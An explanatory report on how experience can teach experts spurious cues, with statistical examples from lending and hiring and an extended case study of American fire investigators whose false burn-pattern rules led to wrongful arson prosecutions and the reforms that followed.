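# Overfitted shortcuts in expert judgement: how experience can teach the wrong cues

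## How practice can teach a cue that does not matter

Procedural expertise is the skill people build through practice at doing or judging something, even if they cannot state it as rules. A good cook knows when to take a dish out of the oven, and an experienced doctor may sense that a patient is getting worse before being able to say why. Both rely on tacit knowledge, which guides what a person does but is hard to put into words. Psychologists have studied tacit knowledge since the 1940s, at first mostly in chess players, and have long disagreed about how far to trust it.

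Practice can teach things that are false. A person can work for decades, judge quickly and confidently, and still rely on a feature of the case that has no bearing on the answer. Researchers have found this among fire investigators, clinical psychologists, emergency physicians and judges, and also in computer models that learn from medical records. In this report, a "judge" is any person or system that makes judgements, such as a loan officer or an algorithm, and a cue is any feature of a case that a judge uses to reach a judgement. A spurious cue is one that has no causal bearing on the outcome, or that only seemed to predict it in the cases the judge learned from.

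### How practice becomes intuition

Most skills begin as instructions. A learner driver tells herself to check the blind spot before changing lanes, which leaves her little attention for anything else. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, say that practice over the next few thousand hours converts declarative knowledge (statements about what to do) into procedural knowledge (knowing how to do it). The steps become automatic, and the driver gradually loses the ability to explain them one by one. This is one reason a great player can make a poor coach. It is also why engineers who want to build an expert's judgement into software can't simply ask the expert, since experts' accounts of their own strategies are often incomplete and sometimes wrong.

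Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who did much of the early work on chess skill, argued in *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?* (1992) that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". He imagines a woman in Singapore who is known for her cooking. When a friend asks how long a dish should stay in the oven, she answers, then adds that she has no systematic rules and just uses her intuition, which is all a matter of experience. In Simon's view, she has stated the modern theory of expertise, in which the situation provides a cue, the cue gives the expert access to information stored in memory, and that information is the answer.

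Simon's everyday comparison is recognising a friend. We know at once who it is, and what we know about the friend comes to mind along with the name, but we can't say which features we recognised or describe them well enough for a stranger to pick the friend out. Simon described the process as a set of "productions", rules of the form *if this condition holds, take this action*. A doctor notices certain symptoms and a diagnosis comes to mind. The diagnosis is then the condition for another production, which brings up the prognosis and the usual treatments. An expert has a huge number of these rules. In 1973 Simon and William Chase estimated that a chess master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. Because masters recognise so many, they can play many weaker opponents at once, with hardly any time to calculate, and still play only a little worse than in a tournament.

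In Simon's account, the cue does not have to be a good one. A production links a condition to an answer, and it works just as fast and is just as hard to describe if the link formed by accident. Simon was explaining other things, and the experts in his examples cook well and win at chess. But if he is right about the mechanism, speed, ease and the inability to give reasons are not evidence for or against skill.

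An experiment that Larrick and Feiler describe shows why it would be rash to make experts spell everything out. Kulatunga-Moruzi, Brooks and Norman (2004) gave doctors either a photograph of a skin condition, a written list of the features visible in it, or the list followed by the photograph. All the listed features were present, but only some mattered for the diagnosis. Residents, the novices of the study, did better when they read the list before seeing the picture. Family doctors and dermatologists did worse with the list, presumably because it disrupted the way they already found the relevant features and passed over the others.

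People may therefore attend to different cues from the ones they say they attend to. A person's judgement policy is the set of weights they actually give to each cue, whether or not they can state them. Researchers usually estimate it by collecting many of the person's decisions and fitting a formula or algorithm that predicts those decisions from the cues. The resulting model predicts what the person will decide, which may be quite different from what is true. The fitted weights can contradict the person's own account even when that account is accurate. Einhorn and Hogarth, in *Behavioral Decision Theory* (1981), a review of research on judgement and choice, give two reasons. A cue that the person watches closely may have hardly varied in the cases studied, so the formula can't detect its influence. Or a cue that the person ignores may be correlated with one they use, and the formula may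 give it weight that belongs to the other.

### Accidents of a small sample

A judge can come to rely on a spurious cue in at least four ways. The past cases may be so few that chance produces a pattern. The cue may predict the outcome only within the range of cases seen. The judge may have believed in the cue beforehand and read it into the cases. Or the judge's own decisions may distort the feedback. Real examples often mix these causes, but each has a different remedy.

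Chance is the easiest to put into numbers. Suppose a lender has made ten loans and remembers which borrowers repaid. She has also noticed twenty yes-or-no features of each borrower, such as whether he wore a hat or signed in blue ink. Each feature is an independent coin flip that has nothing to do with repayment. How likely is it that at least one will look like an excellent predictor, either matching the outcome in at least nine of the ten loans or reversing it in at least nine?

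For a single feature there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely patterns of match and mismatch. One pattern has ten matches, ten patterns have nine, ten have just one, and one has none. That makes 22 impressive patterns:

22 / 1,024 ≈ 0.0215

So any given feature has a chance of about 2% of impressing her, and a chance of 0.9785 of not doing so. All twenty must fail to impress her if she is to escape:

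0.9785²⁰ ≈ 0.65, and 1 − 0.65 = 0.35

A careful lender with a perfect memory thus has about a 35% chance of finding a worthless rule that seems to work nine times in ten. If she had noticed 200 features, the chance would be about 99%.

Suppose the lucky feature is blue ink, and the rule "people who sign in blue repay, and the others don't" fits nine of her ten past loans. The rule will be right about the next loan only half the time, because borrowers are equally likely to sign in blue or not, whether or not they repay. This is overfitting, which means fitting a rule so closely to past cases that it captures their accidents and predicts new cases worse. She could avoid it by refusing to learn from borrowers, but then she would be underfitting, which means using a rule too simple to capture real regularities. For example, if heavily indebted people do default more often, a lender who lends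 to anyone with a job is underfitting.

A better cure is to give her more loans. If she sees 100 loans, with the same twenty features and the same standard, a feature has to match or reverse the outcome in at least 90. The chance that one feature does so by accident is roughly 3 in 10¹⁷, twice the probability of 90 or more heads in 100 tosses. The chance that any of the twenty does so is still below one in a thousand trillion. Even if she lowers her standard to 70 loans out of 100, the chance that any of the twenty meets it is only about 0.16%, whereas with ten loans at least one feature is practically certain to match or reverse seven or more. Accidental match rates cluster more tightly around one half as cases accumulate. Their standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) is about 16 percentage points with ten loans and 5 with a hundred, so a 90% match rate is two and a half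 standard deviations above the average with ten loans and eight with a hundred.

People seem to have poor intuitions about sample size, and training does not reliably correct them. In a study published in 1971, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked sophisticated methodologists and statisticians, including two who had written statistics textbooks, what sample sizes they would consider appropriate in realistic research situations. Kahneman and Klein recall in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that these experts chose badly when they followed their intuitions, and failed to apply rules they certainly knew.

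### Cues that hold only where the judge learned them

Even a large sample can teach a misleading cue if all the cases come from the same place. Suppose the lender moves to a farming district and handles a thousand loans. She correctly learns that truck owners there repay more reliably, since they usually have working farms and therefore income. She then takes a job in a city, where owning a truck is not a sign of income, but she keeps favouring truck owners. A distribution shift is a change between the cases that taught someone a rule and the cases to which they apply it. Her rule was a shortcut, a decision rule that works on familiar cases by using a spurious cue and fails when conditions change.

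In every case the lender had seen, trucks and income went together. Another thousand farm loans would have confirmed her rule. Calling this overfitting is loose, because she did not mistake noise for a pattern.

Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, build a general scheme on this kind of mismatch. They compare the information in the setting where a person learns with the information in the setting where the person uses the lesson. In one of their examples, a personnel manager picks job candidates with a test that has worked well in the past. The local university then lowers its admission standards, so its graduates no longer include highly qualified applicants, but the manager doesn't know this and keeps trusting the test. A bigger sample reduces a mismatch caused only by random noise, but it may not help at all when the settings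 differ systematically, as they do here.

The manager's habit is understandable. Hogarth and colleagues note that projecting the past onto the present is the simplest thing to do, and that even someone who knows the past cases are unrepresentative has no obvious way to correct for this.

### Associations the judge brought along

Sometimes people trust a cue for reasons that have almost nothing to do with the cases they have seen. In an illusory correlation, a person sees a link between two things that, in the cases observed, are unrelated or less related than the person believes. Einhorn and Hogarth take an example from the anthropologist Richard Shweder, the treatment of ringworm with fowl excrement, a remedy suggested by its resemblance to the symptoms. Shweder thought that adults can reason about correlations but often go by likeness instead. Professionals do this too. Kahneman and Klein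 cite Michael Lewis's account of baseball scouts, who had every opportunity to learn which players succeed but still gave too much weight to whether a player looked the part.

A belief in a useless cue can survive many cases. Suppose the lender grew up hearing that a firm handshake is the sign of an honest man. Of her last hundred borrowers, 60 had a firm handshake and repaid, 20 had a firm handshake and defaulted, 15 had a limp one and repaid, and 5 had a limp one and defaulted. The repayment rate is 75% in both groups, so the handshake doesn't predict repayment, but she needs all four numbers to see that. Einhorn and Hogarth argue that people tend to remember how often something happened and pay little attention to how often it did not, partly because tracking both is a burden on memory. If she mainly remembers the 60 borrowers with firm handshakes who repaid, her experience will seem to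 confirm her belief, and more loans will add more such cases.

A whole profession can share beliefs of this sort. Larrick and Feiler stress how much individual expertise depends on collective learning. A medical student, for example, starts from thousands of past studies instead of discovering each treatment at the bedside. This is usually a great advantage, since a textbook draws on many more cases than one career provides. But a profession can pass down a mistake in the same way, as doctors did for centuries with bloodletting, and every new member then meets the first patient already expecting to see the belief confirmed.

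### Feedback that the judge's own decisions distort

In all the examples so far, the judge could in principle have checked the cue against the outcomes. Often the decision itself makes that impossible. A manager finds out how the people she hires perform, but not how the people she turned away would have performed. Learning the outcomes of only the cases one acted on is called selective feedback.

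Some invented numbers make the difficulty plain. A manager interviews 200 applicants and hires the 100 she likes best.

| | Succeed, or would have | Fail, or would have | Does she find out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 80 | 20 | Yes |
| Rejected | 80 | 20 | No |

Her interviews are worthless, since picking candidates at random would have worked as well. But four out of five of the people she picked have worked out, so she will probably credit her own judgement. Her experience would be the same even if the bottom row were 95 and 5, which would mean she was systematically choosing the weaker candidates.

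Einhorn and Hogarth modelled this formally in a 1978 paper on why confidence in poor judgement persists, which they summarise in *Behavioral Decision Theory*. Their model combines the validity of the judgement, the base rate (the share of all applicants who would succeed), the selection ratio (the share the judge accepts) and treatment effects (the influence of the decision itself on the outcome). If the company mentors everyone it hires, a group of whom 60% would have succeeded unaided may reach 80%, and the manager gets the credit for the mentors' work. Einhorn and Hogarth found that judges could become and remain overconfident in poor judgement under a wide range of conditions.

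The best-known example of a treatment effect comes from the medical author Lewis Thomas. Early in the twentieth century, a physician in a New York hospital had a reputation for diagnosing typhoid fever before anyone else could. He believed that the appearance of the tongue revealed the disease, so he felt one patient's tongue after another without washing his hands in between. The patients he picked out did come down with typhoid, because he was infecting them.

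His feedback must have seemed good, because it was plentiful and clear and always agreed with him. To discover his mistake, he would have needed to see what happened to patients he suspected but did not touch. Hogarth used the story in 2001 to introduce the idea of a wicked environment, where feedback is missing, delayed or misleading, so that practice teaches the wrong lessons. In a kind environment, feedback is accurate and plentiful. Weather forecasters work in one. They know within a day whether it rained, and Larrick and Feiler report that when forecasters put the chance of rain at 90%, it rained 90% of the time. A 2015 paper by Hogarth and colleagues extends "wicked" to any systematic mismatch between the setting where people learn and the setting where they use what they learned. That would make the farm lender's environment wicked too, although there was nothing wrong with her feedback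 until she moved.

Someone in the physician's position could test their judgement by sometimes acting against it. Einhorn and Hogarth discuss a waiter who thinks he can tell which customers will tip well and gives those customers better service. They tip well, perhaps because of the service. To find out, he would have to serve some of the promising customers badly and some of the unpromising ones well. If his judgement is sound, the experiment costs him money. A similar test could do much more harm when the decision concerns a sick patient, so practitioners who trust their judgement understandably seldom run it.

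### When an intuition deserves trust

Kahneman had spent his career showing how intuition fails, while Gary Klein had studied people whose intuition succeeds, such as fire commanders and nurses of newborn babies. They began their joint paper expecting to disagree but found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that skilled intuition requires both an environment that provides valid cues and an adequate opportunity to learn them, which means prolonged practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback.

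The first condition demands high environment validity, meaning that the available cues reliably go with the outcome. This doesn't require certainty. Poker has high validity because the better bet wins more often over time, even though it loses on many evenings. Picking stocks has close to none, since any public information that predicted a share's price would already have changed it. Long-term political forecasting is about as bad. In Philip Tetlock's study, highly educated and experienced experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein admit that validity is not always easy to determine, and that the outcome of Tetlock's research was not obvious when he began. Someone deciding whether to trust an expert may therefore have to guess how valid the expert's environment is.

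They are fairly optimistic about the rest. They argue that people will find simple, valid cues where these exist, given enough experience and quick feedback, and that the finding that statistical formulas often outdo clinicians applies mainly where cues are weak. They make an exception for wicked environments, but this exception is large, since it includes the typhoid physician's practice even though they list medicine as a fairly high-validity field.

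Kahneman's own experience suggested that judges cannot tell when their judgements are reliable. As a young man in the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training and felt strongly that he had come to know each one and could predict how he would do. Figures from the training school showed that the assessments had negligible validity, but the feeling did not fade. He named it the illusion of validity. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* explains that confidence often depends more on the internal consistency of the evidence than on its quality. A loan applicant with a pressed suit, neat handwriting and good manners makes a very coherent impression, but the three observations are nearly the same observation, and it may have nothing to do with repayment. Redundant, flimsy evidence produces confident judgements, and other people then believe them because of the confidence.

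A professional with a sound track record can be expert at some tasks and not at others. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule. Auditors who are good with hard data such as accounts receivable may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. A financial analyst may judge a firm's commercial prospects well and still have no idea whether its stock is underpriced. Working beyond one's skill feels much the same as working within it, so neither the professional nor the client can easily tell where the skill stops. Klein had found some professions better at recognising this limit than Kahneman's examples would suggest. Engineers and weather forecasters in particular, who work with clear feedback and direct consequences for error, often decline questions outside their competence.

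Researchers in Klein's tradition most often identify experts by the opinion of their colleagues, and ask for evidence that the consensus reflects real success. This works for a fire captain whose colleagues can see how far the fire spread, but it works badly if a whole profession has learned the same spurious cue, because colleagues will then admire whoever uses it most fluently. Larrick and Feiler therefore insist on superior performance that can be reproduced, and warn against accepting good reasoning as a substitute. Their example is an astrologer, who can reason consistently from the stars to human behaviour even though the predictions don't match what happens.

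## Fire investigators who read arson in burn marks

After a serious fire, an investigator has to work out where it began, what ignited it and whether someone lit it on purpose. The fire has usually destroyed much of the evidence, so the investigator often depends on marks such as charred timber, cracked windows and stains on a floor. For decades American investigators read these marks by rules they had learned from older colleagues. Several of the best-known rules were false, and courts convicted people of murder on testimony that relied on them.

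Fire investigation is hard to learn from experience. Investigators arrive after the fire is out, name a cause, and seldom learn whether they were right, because usually no one else knows for certain how the fire started. A fire commander, by contrast, finds out within minutes whether he has judged a burning building correctly.

### What the marks seemed to show

Most of the rules rested on the belief that a fire set with an accelerant (a liquid such as gasoline, used to speed up a fire) burns hotter than an accidental one. John Lentini's *The Mythology Of Arson Investigation* explains that gasoline releases its heat faster than wood but burns at about the same temperature, and that more air is what makes a fire hotter. The mistake is easy to make because a wood fire started with liquid fuel soon gives off much more heat than one started without it. Lentini is a fire investigator who once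 believed some of the rules himself and later became an expert witness in arson cases, so he is a party to the dispute as well as its main historian.

These are the marks that mattered most, with the reasoning behind each:

| Mark | What investigators inferred | Why it seemed sound | What can cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazed glass (a web of fine cracks) | Very fast heating, perhaps from an accelerant | Sudden heat seems likely to crack glass | Rapid cooling, as when hose water hits a hot pane |
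| Spalled concrete (pieces broken off the surface) | Liquid burned on the floor | Spalling sometimes surrounded a gasoline container | Strong heat, including heat from ordinary contents |
| Puddle-shaped burns on a floor | Someone poured a liquid | Burning liquid can leave such shapes in a short fire | Heat from above, or debris that shields part of the floor |
| Low burning, or holes in the floor | An accelerant carried the fire downwards | Heat rises, so an ordinary fire should spare the floor | Heat from above once the whole room is burning |
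| The lowest burn and deepest char | The fire began there | Wood chars more deeply the longer it burns | A good supply of air once the whole room is burning |

Crazed glass was easy to test, but according to Lentini nobody had tested it before he did. After a 1991 fire in Oakland, California, he found crazed glass only where firefighters had been at work. He then showed in the laboratory that rapid heating never crazes glass but rapid cooling does, so investigators had been mistaking the effect of firefighters' water for evidence of arson.

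Other rules were harder to refute because they were vague. A narrow V-shaped scorch on a wall supposedly indicated a "fast" fire, and large shiny blisters on charred wood (known as alligatoring) supposedly indicated an unusually fast or hot one. No one defined "fast" or "hot", so no one could design an experiment to test the rules. A photograph in one textbook eventually refuted the blister rule by showing quite different patterns on boards from the same fire.

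Many investigators believed that fire burns through wood at one inch in 45 minutes, a rule that could mislead them. In the Pennsylvania case of Han Tak Lee, a fire had burned for 28 minutes and consumed timbers two inches by ten in nominal size. The investigator calculated that this should have taken four and a half hours and concluded that someone had used an accelerant. He had assumed that the wood burned from only one side. As Lentini points out, such a timber is really an inch and a half thick and burns from both sides, so by the investigator's own rule it needs about 0.75 × 45 ≈ 34 minutes. The rate also varies. *Use of damage in fire investigation* (Gorbett, Meacham and colleagues, 2015) describes experiments from 1999 in which char depth varied so widely under controlled heating that the experimenter judged wood a poor guide to how intense a fire had been.

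Sometimes the investigator created the pattern himself. In an Alabama insurance case, an investigator relied on a "trail" of spalled concrete across a basement floor, but he had shovelled the debris off only that strip. When someone cleared the rest, the whole slab was found to be spalled. The court thought his testimony came close to fraud, although an investigator who expects a trail may stop digging in good faith once he finds one.

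### The Lime Street fire

In October 1990 a house burned down on Lime Street in Jacksonville, Florida, killing two women and four children. Gerald Lewis, husband of one of the women, escaped with his three-year-old son. His wife had taken out a restraining order against him, their divorce hearing was days away, and police found a bottle of gasoline in the car where he had been sleeping. *Nightmare On Lime Street* (Folio Weekly, 2010) reports that investigators found window glass without smoke stains, alligatored floorboards, burning low on the walls and "pour patterns" in the hallway. The fire had also spread fast, and they believed a sofa fire would only smoulder. Lewis said he had woken to see a single sofa cushion alight, and that the house went up in flames three to five minutes after he got out of the car.

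Prosecutors planned to seek the death penalty against Lewis and hired Lentini to strengthen their case, which he expected to do. They also brought in John DeHaan, an arson expert from the California Department of Justice, who noticed that a condemned house nearby was almost identical to the one that had burned. With a budget of up to $20,000, the team put in new drywall and carpet, bought the same model of sofa from a family who owned one, and placed bags of clothes in the hallway as they had been on the night of the fire. A firefighter then held a small flame to the sofa.

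According to KETR's *Arson Forensics Sets Old Fire Myths Ablaze*, Lentini had calculated that the fire would take about 20 minutes to reach flashover, the point at which a whole room ignites almost at once, but it took four. The fire left the kind of trail marks on the floor that investigators regarded as proof of a poured liquid, although nobody had poured any. The team repaired the house and burned it again with as much gasoline as was missing from Lewis's bottle, and that fire took about a minute longer to reach flashover.

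A single accidental-type fire was enough to refute the claim that only arson produces such marks, though one fire of each kind can't establish that gasoline makes no difference to speed, let alone that it slows a fire down. The prosecutors dropped the charges in March 1991. They had other reasons too. The defence had found melted pots in the hallway, where Lewis said people had tried to douse the flames, and a driver who confirmed that he had begged her to call for help. A laboratory had also withdrawn its finding of accelerant on his clothes. According to Folio Weekly, the prosecutors thought Lewis's story was more plausible than theirs, but did not think they had proved him innocent.

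### Flashover and the supply of air

A fire that starts on a sofa at first mainly damages the sofa and whatever is directly above it. Hot smoke and gas rise to the ceiling, spread out and form a layer that thickens downwards. The room traps the heat, and the layer radiates it onto everything below. Carpets, tables and curtains heat up and start giving off flammable gas. When the layer reaches about 600 °C, the exposed surfaces ignite more or less together. Flames then reach the floor and the undersides of the furniture, even without a flammable liquid.

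Until flashover, a fire grows by spreading to more fuel. Afterwards, fuel is everywhere and the fire is limited by air. Carman's *Improving the Understanding of Post-Flashover Fire Behavior* describes how oxygen falls to nearly zero in much of the room, so the hot gas there can burn only where it meets fresh air. In a room with one open door, hot gas flows out through the top of the doorway and cooler air flows in at the bottom. The incoming air has momentum and may travel right across the room before the fire uses it up. The fiercest burning occurs along its path, so the worst damage may be beside the door or on the wall facing it, a long way from where the fire began.

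This makes "lowest burn and deepest char" a shortcut in the strict sense. In a fire that stops before flashover, the most damaged spot usually is the origin. After flashover, the same damage mainly shows where the air came in. "Overfitting" describes this only loosely, as it does the case of the lender who trusted truck owners. Crazed glass may be a better example. Lentini guesses that someone once saw a crazed pane near the known origin of a fire, drew a conclusion from it, and repeated that conclusion to a large seminar.

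The fires were also changing. Underwriters Laboratories (2013), an American safety-testing organisation, warned firefighters that modern synthetic furnishings release heat much faster than older ones. In its comparison, a room with modern furniture reached flashover two minutes after firefighters let in air, against more than eight minutes with older furniture. An investigator who trained when furniture was stuffed with cotton and horsehair may have had somewhat better grounds for finding fast fires suspicious, but there would have been no obvious point at which to stop.

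### How investigators learned the rules

Investigators seem to have learned the wrong cues partly because they saw too few cases and too narrow a range of them, and partly because of beliefs they already held. These are three of the four causes described in the previous section. The evidence for how the rules spread is uneven.

There is fairly good evidence that fire investigators learned through apprenticeship. Gorbett and colleagues cite a survey from 2000 of 422 investigators, who had received an average of only 60 hours of training. They infer that most learning took place on the job, where experienced investigators passed on what turned out to be myths. Training hours can't show what the mentors taught, but Bieber, in *Fire Pattern Analysis and Case Study Review in Post-Flashover Fires*, quotes a retired San Francisco investigator who took his first class in 1982 and recalls instructors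 teaching the arson indicators in good faith.

The role of books is the best documented, because anyone can look it up. A 1977 survey for the US government listed the common burn indicators, with a warning that they had "received little or no scientific testing". Three years later the National Bureau of Standards, the federal measurement laboratory, reprinted most of them in a handbook without the warning. Textbook writers then cited the handbook, or one another, and readers assumed that scientists had tested the indicators. Lentini compares this with Britain, where the most widely read textbook correctly attributed cracks in glass to the water used to fight the fire, and the crazed-glass rule never caught on. British investigators presumably saw much the same glass as American ones, so casework alone probably did not teach the rule. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that the profession's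 books did more harm than any individual's misread cases.

Training fires gave investigators misleading experience. At many arson seminars, instructors poured a liquid, lit it and put the fire out early so that students could learn to recognise a pour pattern. The pattern was real and the feedback was prompt and accurate, but students did not see how the floor would have looked after ten more minutes, or how a floor with no liquid on it looks after flashover. Lentini (2012), in *The Evolution of Fire Investigation and Its Impact on Arson Cases*, says that investigators began to accept what fire engineers were telling them only when they let their seminar fires burn for a few minutes past flashover. The rooms used for training can also give a false impression of how a closed room burns, because they often lack an entire wall so that spectators can see, as Aldrick and de la Hunty (2025) note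 in *Navigating the Challenges of Implementing New Fire Investigation Tools in Australia*. These accounts come from people who know the training well, but nobody seems to have counted how many courses worked this way.

There is little evidence that confessions and guilty verdicts taught investigators to trust the marks. An investigator could count a conviction as a success, although the jury may have convicted because it believed him. Lentini makes the narrower claim that an investigator who has used a rule to send someone to prison becomes extremely reluctant to question it. That would explain why people kept a false belief, but not how they acquired it.

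### Investigators in burned rooms

In 2005 agents of the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which investigates arson, built two small bedrooms for a seminar in Las Vegas. The rooms had matching furniture and open doorways. The agents lit a fire in a different place in each and let both burn after flashover for either two minutes or three and a half (Carman's report gives both figures). Hours later, 53 participants who had not seen the fires walked through and named the quarter of each room where they thought the fire had begun.

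Three of the investigators were right about the first room, and a different three were right about the second. If they had all guessed at random, about 13 would have been right each time.

If 53 people guess independently, the chance that three or fewer are right is about 1 in 4,000, and here it happened twice. Ignorance or careless reading of the marks can't explain such a score, because it would scatter the answers and leave about a quarter of them correct. To do much worse, people must have been responding to something in the room that was in the wrong place. This makes the result statistically weaker than it looks, since 53 people misled by the same scorched wall are closer to one observation than to 53. But the same thing went wrong in two rooms where the fires had different origins.

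According to Carman, one of ATF's agents, the investigators probably relied on the lowest burn and deepest char, which participants in such exercises had often taken for the origin. In both rooms, the wall opposite the door was severely damaged because incoming air had fed the flames there. In the first room, the fire had started by the bed near a rear corner. Almost no fresh air reached that corner after flashover, so a pale patch left on the wall by the early flames was still visible and could have shown investigators the origin. In the second room, the fire had started about three feet from the door, and later burning had destroyed every trace of the origin. Even ATF's own staff, who knew where they had lit the fire, could not see the origin in the marks. More practice at reading walls would not have helped with that room, because no valid cue remained.

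Critics have objected that the exercise was unfair. Some participants had little experience, and some were not investigators. They could not move debris or talk to witnesses, as they would at a real scene. Aldrick and de la Hunty describe a dispute in 2019 in which one group insisted that the exercises were demonstrations and not scientific studies, while another, which included Lentini, defended them as a valid warning against identifying a fire's origin by eye. Lentini had already conceded the limitations in 2012, but he argued that they did not change the fact that only three answers were correct, or that the burn marks had misled most of a group who claimed expertise in reading them.

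He seems to be right on the narrow question. Adding novices to a group of experts should pull a bad score towards a quarter, unless the novices are also drawn to the worst damage. The ban on normal scene work matters more, because it means the 6% measures only the reading of marks and is weak evidence of how often a full investigation goes wrong. But investigators did testify based on marks alone, and a wrong origin can lead to further errors. An investigator who looks in the wrong corner finds nothing there that could have started a fire by accident. He may then conclude that someone set the fire with a flame and a liquid, particularly if the carpet has an irregular burn.

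ATF agents repeated the exercise in Oklahoma City in 2007, with 70 investigators and three rooms that burned for different lengths of time after flashover. Aldrick and de la Hunty report that 84% named the right quarter of the room that burned for 30 seconds, 69% for the 70-second room and 25% for the three-minute room. The fire also started in a different place in each room, so burn time may not explain the whole decline. The 53 people who answered for the three-minute room did as well as they would have by guessing, whereas investigators in the earlier exercise did worse. They may all have been guessing, or some may have been misled while others knew about ventilation.

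Real fires mostly resemble the three-minute room. Lentini notes that even the best big-city fire departments might take three minutes to respond, and that neighbours often call only when they see flames coming out of a window, which is a sign of flashover.

Tinsley and Gorbett's 2012 paper, *Fire Investigation Origin Determination Survey*, reported a larger test with a result that at first seems more encouraging. The researchers put photographs and a floor plan of a burned living room online and asked investigators to mark the origin on a grid. They received 586 responses, and more than half of the respondents had led over 100 investigations. The fire had burned for about a minute after flashover, and 73.8% of respondents got the origin right, close to the 69% for the 70-second room in Oklahoma City.

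That figure counts two neighbouring squares as correct. The fire had started under an end table, but Tinsley and Gorbett chose this scene because they expected the photographs to draw people to the next square, at the end of the sofa. They accepted both because, they argued, digging at the scene would have led an investigator from one to the other. Only 23.9% chose the true square. The researchers then supplied measurements of how deeply heat had penetrated the furniture and walls, expecting these to move people to the end table. Instead, the share who chose the true square fell to 19.3%, while the share who felt completely certain rose from 18% to 28%. With either square accepted, accuracy improved slightly, to 77.7%, and Tinsley and Gorbett recommend that investigators collect such measurements. It is equally fair to conclude that the measurements mostly made people more confident that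 the fire had started at the sofa.

Years of experience, certificates and level of education made no statistically significant difference to investigators' accuracy. None named the greatest degree of damage as their main guide to the fire's origin, but 77% rated it highly when asked how much it had influenced them. Tinsley and Gorbett suspect that training has taught investigators not to say they rely on it, but hasn't stopped them from doing so.

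In 2011 Paul Bieber, a defence investigator who founded the Arson Research Project, tested whether fire investigators could tell from a burned floor if a liquid had been poured on it. He burned four furnished rooms past flashover, one of them with about 90 ounces of paint thinner on the floor. All four reached almost the same maximum temperature, though the room with the thinner reached it sooner. He then showed 33 investigators twelve pieces of burned floor, together with photographs and diagrams. In a third of their answers, they said that nobody could tell whether a liquid had been present. Their other answers were right 49.9% of the time. Always answering "no liquid" would have been right two times in three, because only four of the twelve pieces came from the room with the thinner.

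### The Willingham case

In December 1991 a house fire in Corsicana, Texas, killed Cameron Todd Willingham's three young children. Manuel Vasquez, a state fire investigator, reported pour patterns and puddle shapes on the floors of a bedroom and the hallway, which he took as evidence that someone had spread a flammable liquid and lit it. He also testified that the front door's aluminium threshold had melted, that aluminium melts at 1,200 °F, and that a wood fire "does not exceed 800 degrees". He said only an accelerant could explain the difference. The court sentenced Willingham to death in 1992, and Texas executed him in 2004.

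Bieber recorded temperatures above 1,500 °F at floor level in all four of his test rooms, including the three with no accelerant. He also notes that the supposed pour patterns lay along the path of air between the bedroom and the front door, where a fire is expected to do the most damage after flashover. The marks were therefore not a good reason to call the fire arson, though they do not show that it was an accident.

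A Texas fire marshal later said of the testimony from that period, "They were true then, but they aren't now." The physics had not changed, and some of the knowledge was already available. Paul Kirk, who wrote the leading American textbook, had warned in 1969 that investigators who blamed a hole in a floor on flammable liquid were wrong more often than right. In a 2009 review of the case, quoted by Gorbett and colleagues, the fire scientist Craig Beyler faulted the investigators for ignoring what was known at the time about the limits of fire indicators.

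### A written standard and the fight over it

By 1985 the National Fire Protection Association, an American standards body, was worried enough about fire investigation to appoint a technical committee. In 1992 the committee published NFPA 921, a guide that listed many of the old rules as misconceptions and told investigators to test their hypotheses as scientists do. Later editions warn against identifying a liquid from the shape of a floor burn without laboratory analysis.

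Many investigators were furious. If the guide was right, Lentini writes, they had wrongly classified hundreds or thousands of accidental fires as arson. Some mocked the idea that a burning room could produce puddle shapes by itself, calling it "the flashover defense". Others objected to the word "misconception", and the committee removed it from several headings in 1998. The International Association of Arson Investigators argued in court that fire investigation was "less scientific" than other expert fields and should not have to meet the same test of reliability. A federal appeals court rejected the argument in 1998. The association endorsed the guide two years later. In Tinsley and Gorbett's 2012 survey, only 73.6% of investigators regarded the guide as authoritative, and 12.6% marked a pour pattern in a photograph that did not contain one.

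Meanwhile, the share of fires that investigators classed as arson fell steeply. Lentini reports a drop from about 15% of fires nationwide in 1999 to about 6% in 2008, and in Massachusetts from over 20% in 1984 to under 2% in 2008. One journalist credited investigators with making fewer mistakes, while the Massachusetts fire marshal credited public education, visible policing and successful prosecutions. The fall may also reflect a change to the national reporting form, which dropped the word "suspicious" from its category for "incendiary or suspicious" fires, so a fire that an investigator merely has doubts about no longer counts. Lentini thinks that greater caution explains at least some of the fall, mainly because older investigators retired and newer ones had always known about the guide. That seems likely, but no one can calculate from these figures how many accidents investigators once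 called arson.

### Reading the marks with the air in mind

Burn marks can still be useful after flashover. The National Institute of Justice's *Understanding the Impact of Ventilation on Burn Patterns Can Aid Arson Investigations* (2020) reports that researchers at Underwriters Laboratories burned full-size houses and found that the early marks survived when the doors and windows that supplied air were far from the origin. When the researchers took ventilation into account, they could trace the marks in the room where the fire started back to the origin. An investigator who knows where the air came in may therefore be able to tell which damage to discount.

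It is still uncertain how far investigators should discount burn marks as evidence. In more recent experiments, the Fire Safety Research Institute (FSRI) and ATF measured oxygen at 28 points inside burning rooms to find out where flames can exist after flashover. FSRI's *Fire Patterns Based on Oxygen Availability*, from December 2025, describes current guidance as often vague, leaving investigators to rely on terms such as "proximate" to or "remote" from a vent. The researchers had not yet published their findings at that time.

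Several people have tried to turn the reasoning into an explicit procedure. Andrew Cox, an ATF agent, proposed the origin matrix in 2013, and NFPA 921 has included it since 2017. The investigator divides the room into quarters and considers each as a possible origin. For each quarter, the matrix gives the damage to expect, based on the position of the vent and how long the room burned after flashover. The investigator compares these predictions with the actual damage and with other evidence, such as what witnesses saw. The method makes investigators consider the position of the vent before they interpret the burn marks. It also shows that the marks can't identify the quarter of origin after a long burn, because the predicted damage is then the same wherever the fire began. Aldrick and de la Hunty think highly of the matrix but found no recorded validation of it in the twelve years since Cox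 proposed it.

Gorbett and colleagues have proposed their own seven-step procedure. When sixty people tried it on 32 fire scenarios, they located the origin more accurately with it than without it. This is better evidence than there is for the matrix, but many of the scenarios were computer simulations, and working investigators face messier scenes and more pressure to name a culprit.

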